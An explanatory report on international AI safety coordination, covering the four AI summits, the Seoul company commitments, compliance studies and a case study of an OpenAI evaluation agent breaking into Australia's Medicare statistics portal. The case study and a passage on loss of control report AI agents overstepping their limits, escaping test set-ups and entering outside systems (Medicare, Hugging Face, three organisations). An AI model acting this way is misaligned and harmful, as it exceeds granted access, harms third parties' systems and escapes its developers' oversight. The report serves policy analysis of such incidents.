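# International coordination on AI safety as global norms weaken: summits, allied coalitions and small states

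## Why would AI safety need coordination between countries at all?

International coordination on AI safety is the effort by governments to agree on how companies should build, test and release the most capable AI systems, and whom a company must tell when one of its systems does harm. Governments began serious work on it in 2023. Since then they have mostly produced summit texts that are not legally binding, while support for the multilateral system has weakened, most of all in the US government.

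### Frontier AI and the risks that cross borders

The systems in question are *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, observes that a frontier model, unlike a conventional tool, can serve many purposes, and that its full potential is still unclear. This makes regulation harder, because an inspector can test a brake against the one job it has to do, but nobody can list every job a frontier model might do.

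Few companies can pay for the chips, electricity and staff needed to train an advanced AI model, and most of them are American (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google) or Chinese (DeepSeek, Alibaba). Almost every other country gets the technology from abroad.

Misuse in cyber attacks is the best documented of the cross-border risks. A model that finds software flaws helps both defenders and attackers. *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* (iTnews) reports that Australian officials warned their own agencies that the time between a flaw's discovery and its exploitation is falling from days to hours. In June 2026 the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, issued a joint warning. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026) added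 that assumptions about cyber risk can now go out of date within months.

In biology, the fear is that a model could guide someone with modest training through making or altering a pathogen, which used to require an expert. There is less evidence for this risk, partly because nobody can safely run the full experiment. But a resulting epidemic would not stay in the country whose company released the model.

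*Loss of control* means that an AI system acts outside what its developer intended or allowed, and the developer fails to notice or stop it. Most discussion of it was hypothetical until companies began to disclose cases in the summer of 2026. The law firm Sibenco lists two. In one, OpenAI models pursuing a goal in a cyber test exploited an unknown vulnerability, reached the internet and entered the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. In the other, Anthropic models entered the systems of three outside organisations after a test set-up gave them unintended internet access.

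*Unsafe racing* makes all of these worse, because a developer or government that fears falling behind has a reason to shorten testing and release early.

### The Medicare portal incident

Medicare is Australia's universal health insurance programme. Services Australia, the agency responsible for it, runs a public website for Medicare statistics. In June 2026, as part of an internal evaluation, OpenAI gave an unreleased model a question about public medical spending. The model ran as an *agent*, meaning that it had tools for browsing and running code and could take many steps on its own. It lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

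The fullest timeline comes from almost 100 pages of emails and texts tabled in the Australian parliament, which Information Age summarised in *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian eastern time, it moved on to the Medicare portal. (Other reports give 18 June, probably because of the time difference.) It found a way to run instructions on the server through the public reporting interface, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file and read it back. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records.

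OpenAI's security team had logged the incident by 12 August, 54 days later, during a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September, after another 29 days, the company emailed a Services Australia inbox for public tip-offs, where nobody read the message until the next afternoon. Staff confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September and, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026), told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber and signals intelligence agency, the same day. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard nine days after the email. A *safety institute* is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. The public learned of the breach on 24 September. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) described it as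 possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

Australia was able to repair its own server and complain to OpenAI. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese conveyed "extreme concern" to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and a parliamentary inquiry asked for an explanation. The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) that Altman declined to appear and sent Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, who apologised on 6 October.

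Australia had no right to be told about the breach. At the same hearing, OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged that they could decide for themselves whether to notify. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*, no reporting system in the United States generally requires a company to disclose dangerous AI behaviour when it discovers it. Australia also had no AI-specific law that would have allowed an official to examine the model beforehand or halt the run.

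Criminal law offered little more. The Australian Federal Police did not investigate because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, an article from the news aggregator HeadTopics. The article also states that the agent broke no current law, though that is less settled than it sounds. Several Australian experts had called for a prosecution, and Albanese did not directly answer when reporters asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges on a technicality, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

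On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, which include options for a new offence of failing to prevent harmful conduct by an AI model. Albanese announced that Australia would require companies to report breaches, but the recommendation, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is that government should "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting. The legislation is due in parliament in 2027.

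Albanese called the direct implications minor, and the case is better evidence about notice and jurisdiction than about damage. It was also partly a domestic security failure, which no agreement with another country would fix. The portal had a vulnerability that a human intruder might have found, and the government had advised agencies that they could stay protected without access to the most advanced models if they fixed long-neglected basics.

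### Three problems for coordination to solve

Economists call the first problem an externality, meaning that harm falls on others. OpenAI ran the test and stood to learn from it, while Services Australia had to clean up. Suppose a precaution costs a developer *c* and reduces expected harm by *H* (the fall in probability times the size of the damage). The world gains from the precaution whenever *c* < *H*, but a developer that bears only a share *s* of the harm gains only when *c* < *sH*. For example, with invented figures of *c* = $1 million, *H* = $5 million and *s* = one tenth, the developer would spend $1 million to save itself $500,000, so it does not take the precaution.

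Domestic liability law raises *s* for victims in the developer's own country. For victims abroad, *s* stays low unless their government can reach the developer or the developer's government acts for them. Australia had some bargaining power because OpenAI and Anthropic were both waiting for clearance of large data centres in which they had agreed to be the main buyers of computing power. *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the parliamentary committee's early advice relied on similar bargaining power. It recommended that companies be allowed to train new models in Australia only if security agencies get early access to them. A country where no AI company wants to build anything cannot attach such a condition.

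The second problem is that *competition lowers standards*. Developers told British MPs that they would not release unsafe models. But according to the Society for Computers & Law's summary, *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the committee heard evidence that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them. Former employees described commercial pressures that can discourage staff from raising concerns. If careful testing delays a company's release by a month and a rival skips it, the careful company falls behind.

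Governments face a similar choice. A country with strict rules may lose investment to a laxer one, or provoke the country where the companies are based. Washington had already attacked Australian plans for online safety rules as "censorship", and TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) describes AI regulation as a further strain on that relationship. A rule that binds every competitor removes the disadvantage of being cautious. This may be why Kwon told the inquiry that representatives of society should decide more, "so we are not making all these decisions", although Kwon's company was also waiting for planning clearance and so had another reason to be agreeable.

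The British committee's view that effective safeguards raise trust, and that trust speeds up adoption, is a serious objection to this second argument. If the committee is right, a country gains by regulating alone and has less need to wait for others. How far that holds probably depends on the duty imposed. The worry about rivals applies mainly to rules that can delay a release for months, because those cost a company a good deal, while a reporting rule costs it little. The committee asks for both a domestic bill and an international convention.

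The third problem is *unequal ability to detect and respond*. OpenAI had logs of what its agent did, while Australia's server raised no alarm. Australia is well equipped by world standards, with a signals agency, a safety institute and a round-the-clock security operations centre, but it still took five days after the email to confirm a vulnerability. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, has said that the time between the detection of a flaw and its exploitation has fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours. The government's advisory describes a fall from days to hours, though the two figures may not measure the same thing. Five days is a long time to respond to an attacker who needs only hours, and many governments would have taken longer.

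When countries pool warnings and testing, a warning that one state receives can protect the rest, and a dozen governments don't each need to build a laboratory to test the same model. *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026), by the London think tank Chatham House, similarly concludes from earlier cyber crises that middle powers are stronger when they work together.

National law is unlikely to be enough on its own. Australia's proposed standards would apply to frontier companies operating in Australia, including OpenAI. They would have much less hold on a developer with no customers or buildings there, whose agent could reach the same portal. Even for companies Australia can regulate, the plan depends partly on other countries. According to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), the Australian committee's final report envisages evaluators with "employee-like access" inside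 AI companies, and suggests that companies training models offshore could meet the requirement through the network of safety institutes. For those companies, the rule would only work if foreign institutes cooperated.

### From communiqué to treaty

Governments have several instruments for such cooperation, and the duty to report an incident is a convenient example for telling them apart.

A *communiqué* is the statement that ministers or leaders issue at the end of a meeting. It records what they discussed and could agree to say, for example that incident reporting matters. A government that ignores it risks some embarrassment. A *declaration* is a text that governments endorse politically but that creates no legal duty. It carries more weight than a communiqué because states sign up to it by name, so critics can later hold a particular government to specific wording.

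A *company commitment* comes from the developer. Kwon made one in Sydney when he told the inquiry that OpenAI would in future notify affected parties of breaches immediately. Unlike a declaration among governments, a company commitment applies directly to the people who run the models, but the company can usually rewrite it.

A *technical standard* specifies how to do something. For incident reporting, it would set out which events count as incidents, what a report contains, who receives it and by when. Kwon testified that in August OpenAI was still "trying to come up with a standard to apply". Standards are formally voluntary, but they can become strict obligations once a law, a purchasing contract or an insurer requires them. New Australian rules already give firms 72 hours to disclose an intrusion. If a 72-hour deadline had applied from when OpenAI logged the Medicare breach, Canberra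 would have heard by 15 August. The company itself did not know about the breach for the 54 days before that log entry, so the standard would also have to cover monitoring to address that delay.

A *treaty* is an agreement that binds states under international law once they ratify it. It could require the United States to make its companies notify foreign governments. But a treaty binds only the states that join, most treaties let members leave, and a treaty normally binds companies only through the national law that puts it into effect. This ranking is based on legal force rather than results, and a precise standard that a regulator enforces can change more behaviour than a treaty full of vague duties.

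All of these rest on *norms*, which are shared expectations of how states or companies ought to behave, whether or not they are law. For example, a norm may be forming that whoever runs an AI agent should promptly tell a foreign government when the agent has broken into that government's systems. Norms can also weaken. A *coalition* is a group of states that agrees on something without waiting for universal consent. The likely members here are *middle powers* and *small states*. Middle powers have real economic or diplomatic weight but do not lead in frontier AI, such as Canada, Japan, Germany and Australia. Small states, such as Singapore, New Zealand and Estonia, have fewer than about ten million people, the threshold used by the Forum of Small States at the UN.

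These are the main forums in which governments negotiate on AI.

| Forum | Members | Instrument |
|---|---|---|
| AI summits (since 2023) | Governments and companies that the host invites; the list varies | Declarations, company commitments |
| G7 | Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, United Kingdom, United States; the EU also takes part | Communiqués, voluntary code of conduct for companies |
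| G20 | 19 countries, the EU and (since 2023) the African Union | Leaders' declarations |
| OECD | 38 countries at the end of 2025, mostly high-income | Non-binding recommendations |
| United Nations | 193 states | Non-binding General Assembly resolutions; treaties |
| Council of Europe | 46 European states; others may join its AI convention | Treaty |
| Network of safety institutes | Nine countries and the EU at its launch in November 2024 | Joint tests, shared technical methods |

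## What did each AI summit commit anyone to?

Governments volunteer to host the AI summits. The host picks the theme, invites whom it likes and circulates a draft, and the other governments decide whether to endorse the final text. The summits have no founding treaty, permanent secretariat or fixed membership. Four have taken place: at Bletchley Park in England (November 2023), in Seoul (May 2024), in Paris (February 2025) and in New Delhi (February 2026).

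None of the summit declarations creates a legal duty, so what a government committed to depends largely on the verbs. A government that "resolves" to do something has at least stated an intention, and critics can later check whether it followed through. One that "encourages" something is asking others to act. One that "takes note of" a document only acknowledges that it exists, and diplomats often choose the phrase for papers they would rather not endorse.

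Officials settle most of a summit statement's wording before leaders arrive, so the leaders mostly just decide whether to sign. The Council of the EU's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the timetable for Paris. In December 2024 the member states authorised the European Commission to negotiate. The Commission took drafts to a working party of national officials on 14, 21 and 31 January, collected written comments and submitted the final version on 4 February. All delegations had voted in favour by the evening of 6 February, according to the Council of the EU's *End of Written Procedure* (2025), and the summit opened on 10 February. The New Delhi text followed a similar course. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft dated 10 February, matches the final version almost word for word, except that it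 has the placeholders "A", "B", "C" in its list of endorsers.

### Bletchley Park, November 2023

According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), Britain convened the summit to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI. All 28 countries attending, including the United States and China, endorsed the declaration, as did the EU. New Zealand joined it in October 2024.

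In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the endorsers affirmed that the most capable models have "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". The declaration singles out cybersecurity and biotechnology and covers both misuse and "unintended issues of control". This is a strong description of the danger for a text that both the United States and China accepted.

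The promises are much weaker than the diagnosis, and a government could keep them all without passing a law. Governments resolved to "intensify and sustain" their cooperation and to identify, understand and "as appropriate act" on frontier risks. They agreed to build risk-based policies, while recognising that national approaches may differ. They said developers have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but only encouraged them to be open about how they measure and reduce dangerous capabilities.

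Two outcomes outside the declaration had more practical content. First, the countries agreed to an annual "State of the Science" review of AI safety research, according to Technology Decisions' *Australia signs the Bletchley Declaration at AI Safety Summit*. This became the International AI Safety Report, which the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. An interim version came out in time for Seoul, and the first full one in January 2025. The report assesses the evidence but doesn't recommend policies, which has probably helped governments with very different policies to keep supporting it.

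The second outcome was a statement on safety testing from a smaller group of allies and partners. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the leaders of ten countries and the EU, along with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. They recognised the importance of governments and developers working together on testing. China was not in this group.

### Seoul, May 2024

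South Korea and Britain co-chaired the second summit, where leaders met online. The agenda was wider than the first summit's, and Maeil Business Newspaper's *Global leaders adopt Seoul Declaration at AI Seoul Summit* described the extension of the consensus from safety to innovation and inclusiveness as the biggest achievement. Governments agreed on three texts, all of which are in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

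Leaders of ten countries and the EU, the same eleven as in the Bletchley testing statement, endorsed the Seoul Declaration. The declaration is general and does not mention severe or catastrophic harm. An annex, the Seoul Statement of Intent, expresses a "shared ambition" to develop an international network for the science of AI safety. The network of safety institutes launched six months later grew out of this annex.

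The annex also lists steps that cooperation "may include", among them sharing information about models and monitoring "AI harms and safety incidents". The leaders of Australia and the United States both endorsed that sentence. Two years later, when an American company's agent broke into the Medicare portal, the Australian government could not invoke it, because it did not oblige any government to take those steps.

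On the second day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed the Seoul Ministerial Statement, the most specific text about AI's dangers that governments have produced at these summits. Three countries that had signed the Bletchley Declaration, Brazil, China and Ireland, did not sign it. (*France's AI Action Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives Seoul only 11 signatories because it counts the leaders' text alone.)

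The ministers described two kinds of severe risk. One is that a model meaningfully helps a non-state group develop, produce, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons. The other is that a model evades human oversight, for example by getting round safeguards, deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without permission. The ministers also discussed *capability thresholds*, which are defined levels of dangerous ability at which extra duties or consultations begin. These thresholds let a developer and a regulator agree in advance which test result should stop a release.

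In the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the hosts announced that countries were "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". The ministers themselves were more cautious, planning to work with companies and researchers to identify thresholds "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit. This was the only target date that governments set for their own policy work at any of the four summits, and nobody had to adopt the proposals.

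### The Seoul company commitments

The most demanding text of the series was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed at Seoul. Nine were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. Samsung Electronics and Naver signed from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Mistral AI from France and Cohere from Canada. The sixteenth was Zhipu.ai from China, whose government endorsed none of the Seoul texts. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that more companies joined on 7 February 2025. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, named them as Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI, bringing the total to 20.

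Each company undertook to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the Paris summit. The full wording is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy in an archive of AI policy documents. A company has to

- assess a model's risks before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training;
- set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated, with concrete examples, and monitor how close a model comes to them;
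- explain how it will keep risks below the thresholds, including how it will protect the *weights* (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft;
- follow a set procedure if a model reaches a threshold.

If no mitigation can keep the risk below the threshold, the company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

Suppose a company decides that a model must not give a beginner meaningful help in making a pathogen, but tests before release show that it does. The company adds safeguards and tests again. If the model still gives that help, the company has promised not to release it, and possibly to stop developing it. No government has accepted a comparable obligation at any of the summits.

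But the company keeps control of nearly every step. It sets the threshold, with government input only "as appropriate", runs the test and judges whether the safeguards are good enough. Its approach "may evolve", provided that it publishes its reasons. It may withhold information from the public if disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. It should then share the details with trusted actors such as its home government, which the signatories defined as the government of the country where the company has its headquarters. For OpenAI that is the US government, so even full compliance would not have entitled Australia to a warning about the Medicare breach.

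By December 2025, twelve of the 20 signatories had published frameworks, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba had not signed.

### Paris, February 2025

France called its meeting the AI Action Summit and co-chaired it with India. The Council of the EU's paper describes a broader scope than before, with five topics: AI for the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Safety, previously the subject of the summit, was now part of one topic.

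The published lists of endorsers differ. The French presidency's first release of the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) has 73 numbered entries, which count Estonia twice and include UN bodies, campaign groups and the company Hugging Face. The version on the website of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) removes the duplicate, adds Cambodia and leaves out the private bodies. The usual figure of 60 comes from this version, which lists 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission.

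The signatories set out priorities such as narrowing digital divides, avoiding market concentration and making AI environmentally sustainable. They reported the launch of a platform and incubator for public-interest AI, with nine founding countries, and welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency. They also recognised the need for a network of observatories on AI and jobs. CSIS judged the concrete actions "comparatively few".

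On safety, the signatories commended Bletchley and Seoul, "noted" the voluntary commitments made there, and called for a global reflection that would include safety. The only specific risk they promised to keep addressing was false or manipulated content, which they described as a risk to "information integrity". The statement does not mention catastrophic or severe harm, and it does not include the proposals on thresholds that ministers had hoped to have ready by then.

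The United States and Britain both declined to sign. The US government gave no formal reasons, according to the legal magazine Law Gazette. Vice President JD Vance's speech in Paris is the best guide to its thinking. He argued against heavy regulation of AI and warned, DW reported, that partnering with cheap technology from authoritarian states "means chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". The new administration, three weeks in office, was also likely to dislike that the statement tied AI governance to UN processes and the Sustainable Development Goals, listed gender equality among the questions to consider, and treated market concentration as a problem when most of the dominant companies are American.

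Britain's complaint was nearly the opposite. A government spokesperson said in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* that Britain agreed with much of the text but found that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". Five months later Baroness Twycross (2025), a minister in the House of Lords, gave the same explanation in a letter and noted that Britain had signed separate Paris agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity.

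Britain's stated reason for not signing the Paris statement fits the text, which contains little on security, but it fits Britain's conduct less well. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, told the BBC that it was hard to pinpoint what in the statement the government disagreed with. A year later Britain endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which has less on global governance than the Paris statement and only general language on security. If vagueness was enough reason to refuse in 2025, it should also have been enough in 2026. An obvious alternative explanation is that Britain did not want to be seen opposing Washington, although the public record does not establish this.

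### New Delhi, February 2026

India built its AI Impact Summit around access and development. The New Delhi Declaration has seven pillars, which the hosts called *chakras*: skills, social empowerment, trustworthiness, energy efficiency, science, access to AI resources, and economic growth. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that many had hoped the meeting would open a path for middle powers, so that the benefits of AI would not stay with a handful of American and Chinese companies. It describes the week as big on investment and "thinner on binding commitments".

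The endorsers "take note of" most of what the summit produced: a charter on spreading access to AI, a collection of successful uses for other countries to copy, a network of scientific institutions, and guides to retraining workers. The text is about two pages long and contains the word "voluntary" ten times, but never "safety" or "risk". The nearest equivalent is a paragraph on "Secure and Trusted AI", in which governments note that understanding "potential security aspects remains important" and recognise the role of "industry-led voluntary measures". They also recognise a Trusted AI Commons, a shared library of testing tools and good practice. India also obtained some voluntary pledges from companies, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments (Global Government Forum, *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*, 2026).

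Reports of the number of endorsers range from 86 to 92, depending on the date and on whether the source counted international organisations as well as countries. Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reported that when the summit closed on 21 February, the Indian IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw announced 86 countries and two international organisations, a total of 88. The two organisations are the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported on 24 February that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined. An undated list in the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) has 89 names, including Bangladesh but not the other two, so it seems to date from between those announcements. Colombia joined later, and the list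 that India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) carried on 31 May has 90 countries and the same two organisations, 92 in all.

The United States and China were both among the original 88 signatories. The wording plausibly explains Washington's change of mind since Paris. The New Delhi text does not mention the United Nations, the Sustainable Development Goals, human rights, gender equality, market concentration or governance. It refers instead to respect for national sovereignty, industry-led measures and policies that "enable innovation". A government that opposes international AI rules could sign this without conceding anything. The US signature also suggests that the other signatories were not its main objection in Paris, since in New Delhi it endorsed a text alongside China, Russia, Iran and Cuba.

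### Breadth against precision

| Text | Endorsers | Severe or catastrophic risk named? | Deadline | Follow-up | Absent or refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration (Nov 2023) | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand from Oct 2024 | Yes, "catastrophic" | None | Scientific report (agreed alongside), another summit in 2024 | No country that attended |
| Seoul Declaration, leaders (May 2024) | 10 countries and the EU | No | None | Network of safety institutes | 18 Bletchley countries, including China |
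| Seoul Ministerial Statement (May 2024) | 27 countries and the EU | Yes, "severe" | Proposals on thresholds before Paris, as an "ambition" | Cooperation between safety institutes | Brazil, China, Ireland |
| Seoul company commitments (May 2024) | 16 companies; 20 from Feb 2025 | Yes, "severe" | Safety frameworks by the Paris summit | None | DeepSeek, Alibaba |
| Paris statement (Feb 2025) | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | No | None | Public-interest AI platform, observatories on energy and jobs | United States and United Kingdom refused |
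| New Delhi declaration (Feb 2026) | 86 countries and 2 organisations at adoption; 90 and 2 by 31 May 2026 | No | None | Voluntary platforms and guides | Nigeria, South Africa and Thailand, which had signed in Paris |

A host wants many signatories and a meaningful text, but these aims conflict. Suppose every government has a strictest wording it would sign. A joint text can then be no stricter than the least strict of these wordings, so adding a signatory can lower the limit but never raise it. Going from 28 countries to 90 therefore makes a precise text less likely, even if most of the 90 would have accepted one.

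The number of signatories only partly explains what each summit's text committed them to. The Bletchley declaration and the Seoul ministers' statement had almost the same number, but only the Seoul statement included thresholds and a date. China's absence may have made that easier. What governments would accept also changed between summits. The US administration that endorsed the Seoul texts in May 2024 had left office by the Paris summit, so later hosts who wanted a US signature needed wording that the new administration would accept. The US and UK did not sign the Paris declaration, in which France kept its language on the UN and sustainability, but both signed India's, which dropped that language.

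It is also easier for governments to name a danger than to act on it, which helps to explain why both the United States and China signed the Bletchley Declaration even though its language was the gravest of the series. The declaration warned of "catastrophic" harm but did not require any signatory to test a model or delay a release.

Hosts can soften the trade-off by producing more than one text, so that a smaller group can agree to more exact terms without driving the larger one away. Britain did this in 2023 with its side statement on testing, and Seoul did it in 2024 with separate documents for leaders, ministers and companies. But the smaller text may leave out countries whose companies matter, as happened with China in both years.

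### Did the summits drift from safety to promotion?

Critics say the summits have slid from safety towards trade fair, and the official names support them: AI Safety Summit, AI Seoul Summit, AI Action Summit, AI Impact Summit. So does the change in governments' wording, from "catastrophic" harm to "potential security aspects" in just over two years. Neither of the two later declarations mentions the proposals on thresholds, the only piece of work with a date attached, or the International AI Safety Report, which the first summit had commissioned. The New Delhi summit closed with investment that Fortune's headline put at $200 billion.

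The drift away from safety was uneven. Seoul widened the agenda to innovation and inclusion but also produced the most precise language on danger, so a broader theme does not by itself push safety out. Bletchley's declaration also covered AI's benefits. It opens with AI's "enormous global opportunities" and has passages on the digital divide and on helping developing countries build capacity. The declarations cover only part of the safety work that governments were doing. The scientific report and the network of safety institutes both began at summits and continued separately, so their absence from the New Delhi text does not mean that governments had abandoned them. The declarations do show a drift in what governments were prepared to say together in public, which matters because critics can later quote a declaration back at a government.

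The hosts would reply that summits should address more than safety. France and its co-signatories stressed the "need and urgency" of narrowing inequalities and helping developing countries to build their own AI capacity. India's declaration starts from welfare for all and holds that AI's promise is best realised when humanity shares the benefits. For most of the 90 countries listed as endorsing it, this is a reasonable order of priorities. They build no frontier models, and a ministry that cannot afford computing power has more immediate worries than a model that escapes human oversight. Bhutan, Fiji and Seychelles endorsed the New Delhi text and none of the earlier ones. They would have had little reason to attend summits that discussed only the dangers of other countries' products, and safety rules will eventually need wide support.

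That defends the choice of subject, but the New Delhi declaration is as weak on access as on safety. No government promised chips, money, data or models to any other. The charter on access is "voluntary and non-binding", and the endorsers only took note of it. The reply would be convincing on its own terms if India had traded strong language on risk for firm promises on access. Instead, developing countries gained recognition of their priorities and some shared libraries and guides, which may prove useful but depend on voluntary contributions.

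### Geneva, June 2027

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in June 2027. The Seoul ministers set a task for the Paris summit in their statement, but the New Delhi declaration contains no unfinished proposal, expected report or deadline for Geneva, and it does not mention a further summit. The Swiss hosts can therefore choose the theme. Switzerland endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, the Seoul Ministerial Statement and the Paris and New Delhi texts. If it wants to return to thresholds for severe risk, it can start from the wording that it and 26 other countries accepted in Seoul in 2024.

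## Have the promises been kept?

Most of the American developers have published the safety documents they promised. It is much harder to establish whether they followed those documents when making decisions about their models. Researchers who grade the companies work almost entirely from public material, so a high mark means that a company disclosed something relevant, while a low mark can mean either that it did nothing or that it did not disclose what it did.

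### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, including testing models before release, protecting model weights and sharing information about dangerous abilities. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the original wording. Two researchers scored all 16 companies on every question. They initially agreed on 76% of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

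The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the 16 scored zero. The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but that is too high if eleven companies scored zero and none scored above two thirds. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with the government, through their agreements with the US safety institute. The highest average was 92%, for watermarking, but this overstates how well companies did because many of those that passed make no images or audio.

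These results are dated because the evidence stops at the end of 2024, but one weakness persisted. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, grades nine developers in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index records that OpenAI had no written requirement to notify any outside body of a serious incident. It collected evidence until 3 June 2026, sixteen days before OpenAI's agent was inside the Medicare portal.

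### The Hiroshima reports

The G7 set up the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023, during Japan's presidency. Its reporting framework, which the OECD runs, opened in February 2025. Companies fill in a questionnaire on seven areas, including risk assessment, security and incident management, and the OECD publishes their answers in full.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had filed substantive reports by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's index. Meta, xAI and Mistral had not, although all three are based in G7 countries. The other three companies in the index, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now called Z.ai), are based outside the G7.

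Half of the eligible companies took part, but the index only checks that a report exists. According to *Unmitigated?* (2026), even the improved questionnaire of May 2026 does not ask which risks a company faces, or which safeguard is meant to deal with which risk. A developer could answer every question about its risk management without mentioning biological weapons.

### Scoring a promise to set thresholds

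The Seoul commitments are harder to score because each company decides what counts as keeping them. For example, the companies promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless mitigated. A scorer can start by checking whether a company has published a safety framework, where the thresholds should appear, and whether the framework contains any.

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list, shows that six of the 20 signatories had published nothing by December 2025. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts those two as failures as well, for a total of eight. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the other twelve companies' frameworks.

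| Result | What the company had published by December 2025 | Signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | A framework with capability thresholds | Amazon, Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI |
| Partly kept | A framework without such thresholds, or a document that does not address severe risks | Cohere, IBM, Naver, Nvidia, Samsung |
| Broken | No framework | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

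A stricter test would also require that an outsider could tell when a model had crossed a risk threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds depended on words like "severe" or "acceptable", with no measurable condition. By this test, probably no signatory has fully kept the promise.

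The companies' overall scores ran from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. The scores measure quality, and a company could score 18% without breaking any commitment it made in Seoul, because those commitments did not include matching the nuclear industry. Still, a company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, so the low scores are not just the result of an impossible standard.

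Google DeepMind made its framework's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research less precise. An earlier version gave the example of doubling the 2020–2024 pace, which an outsider could at least have tried to measure. The next version refers only to acceleration from "historical rates". Zhu (2026) points out in *Silent Revision* that the company's announcement described its capability levels as "sharpened".

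There is very little evidence on whether companies act on their thresholds when a model crosses them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that outside assessments of compliance remain limited because most frameworks are recent, public information is scarce and no standardised external audits exist.

### Late and missing documents

When the frameworks were due in February 2025, the Midas Project, an American watchdog, judged that ten of the 16 original signatories had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. It also found the published thresholds vague and gave its highest grade, a B-, to Anthropic, according to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*.

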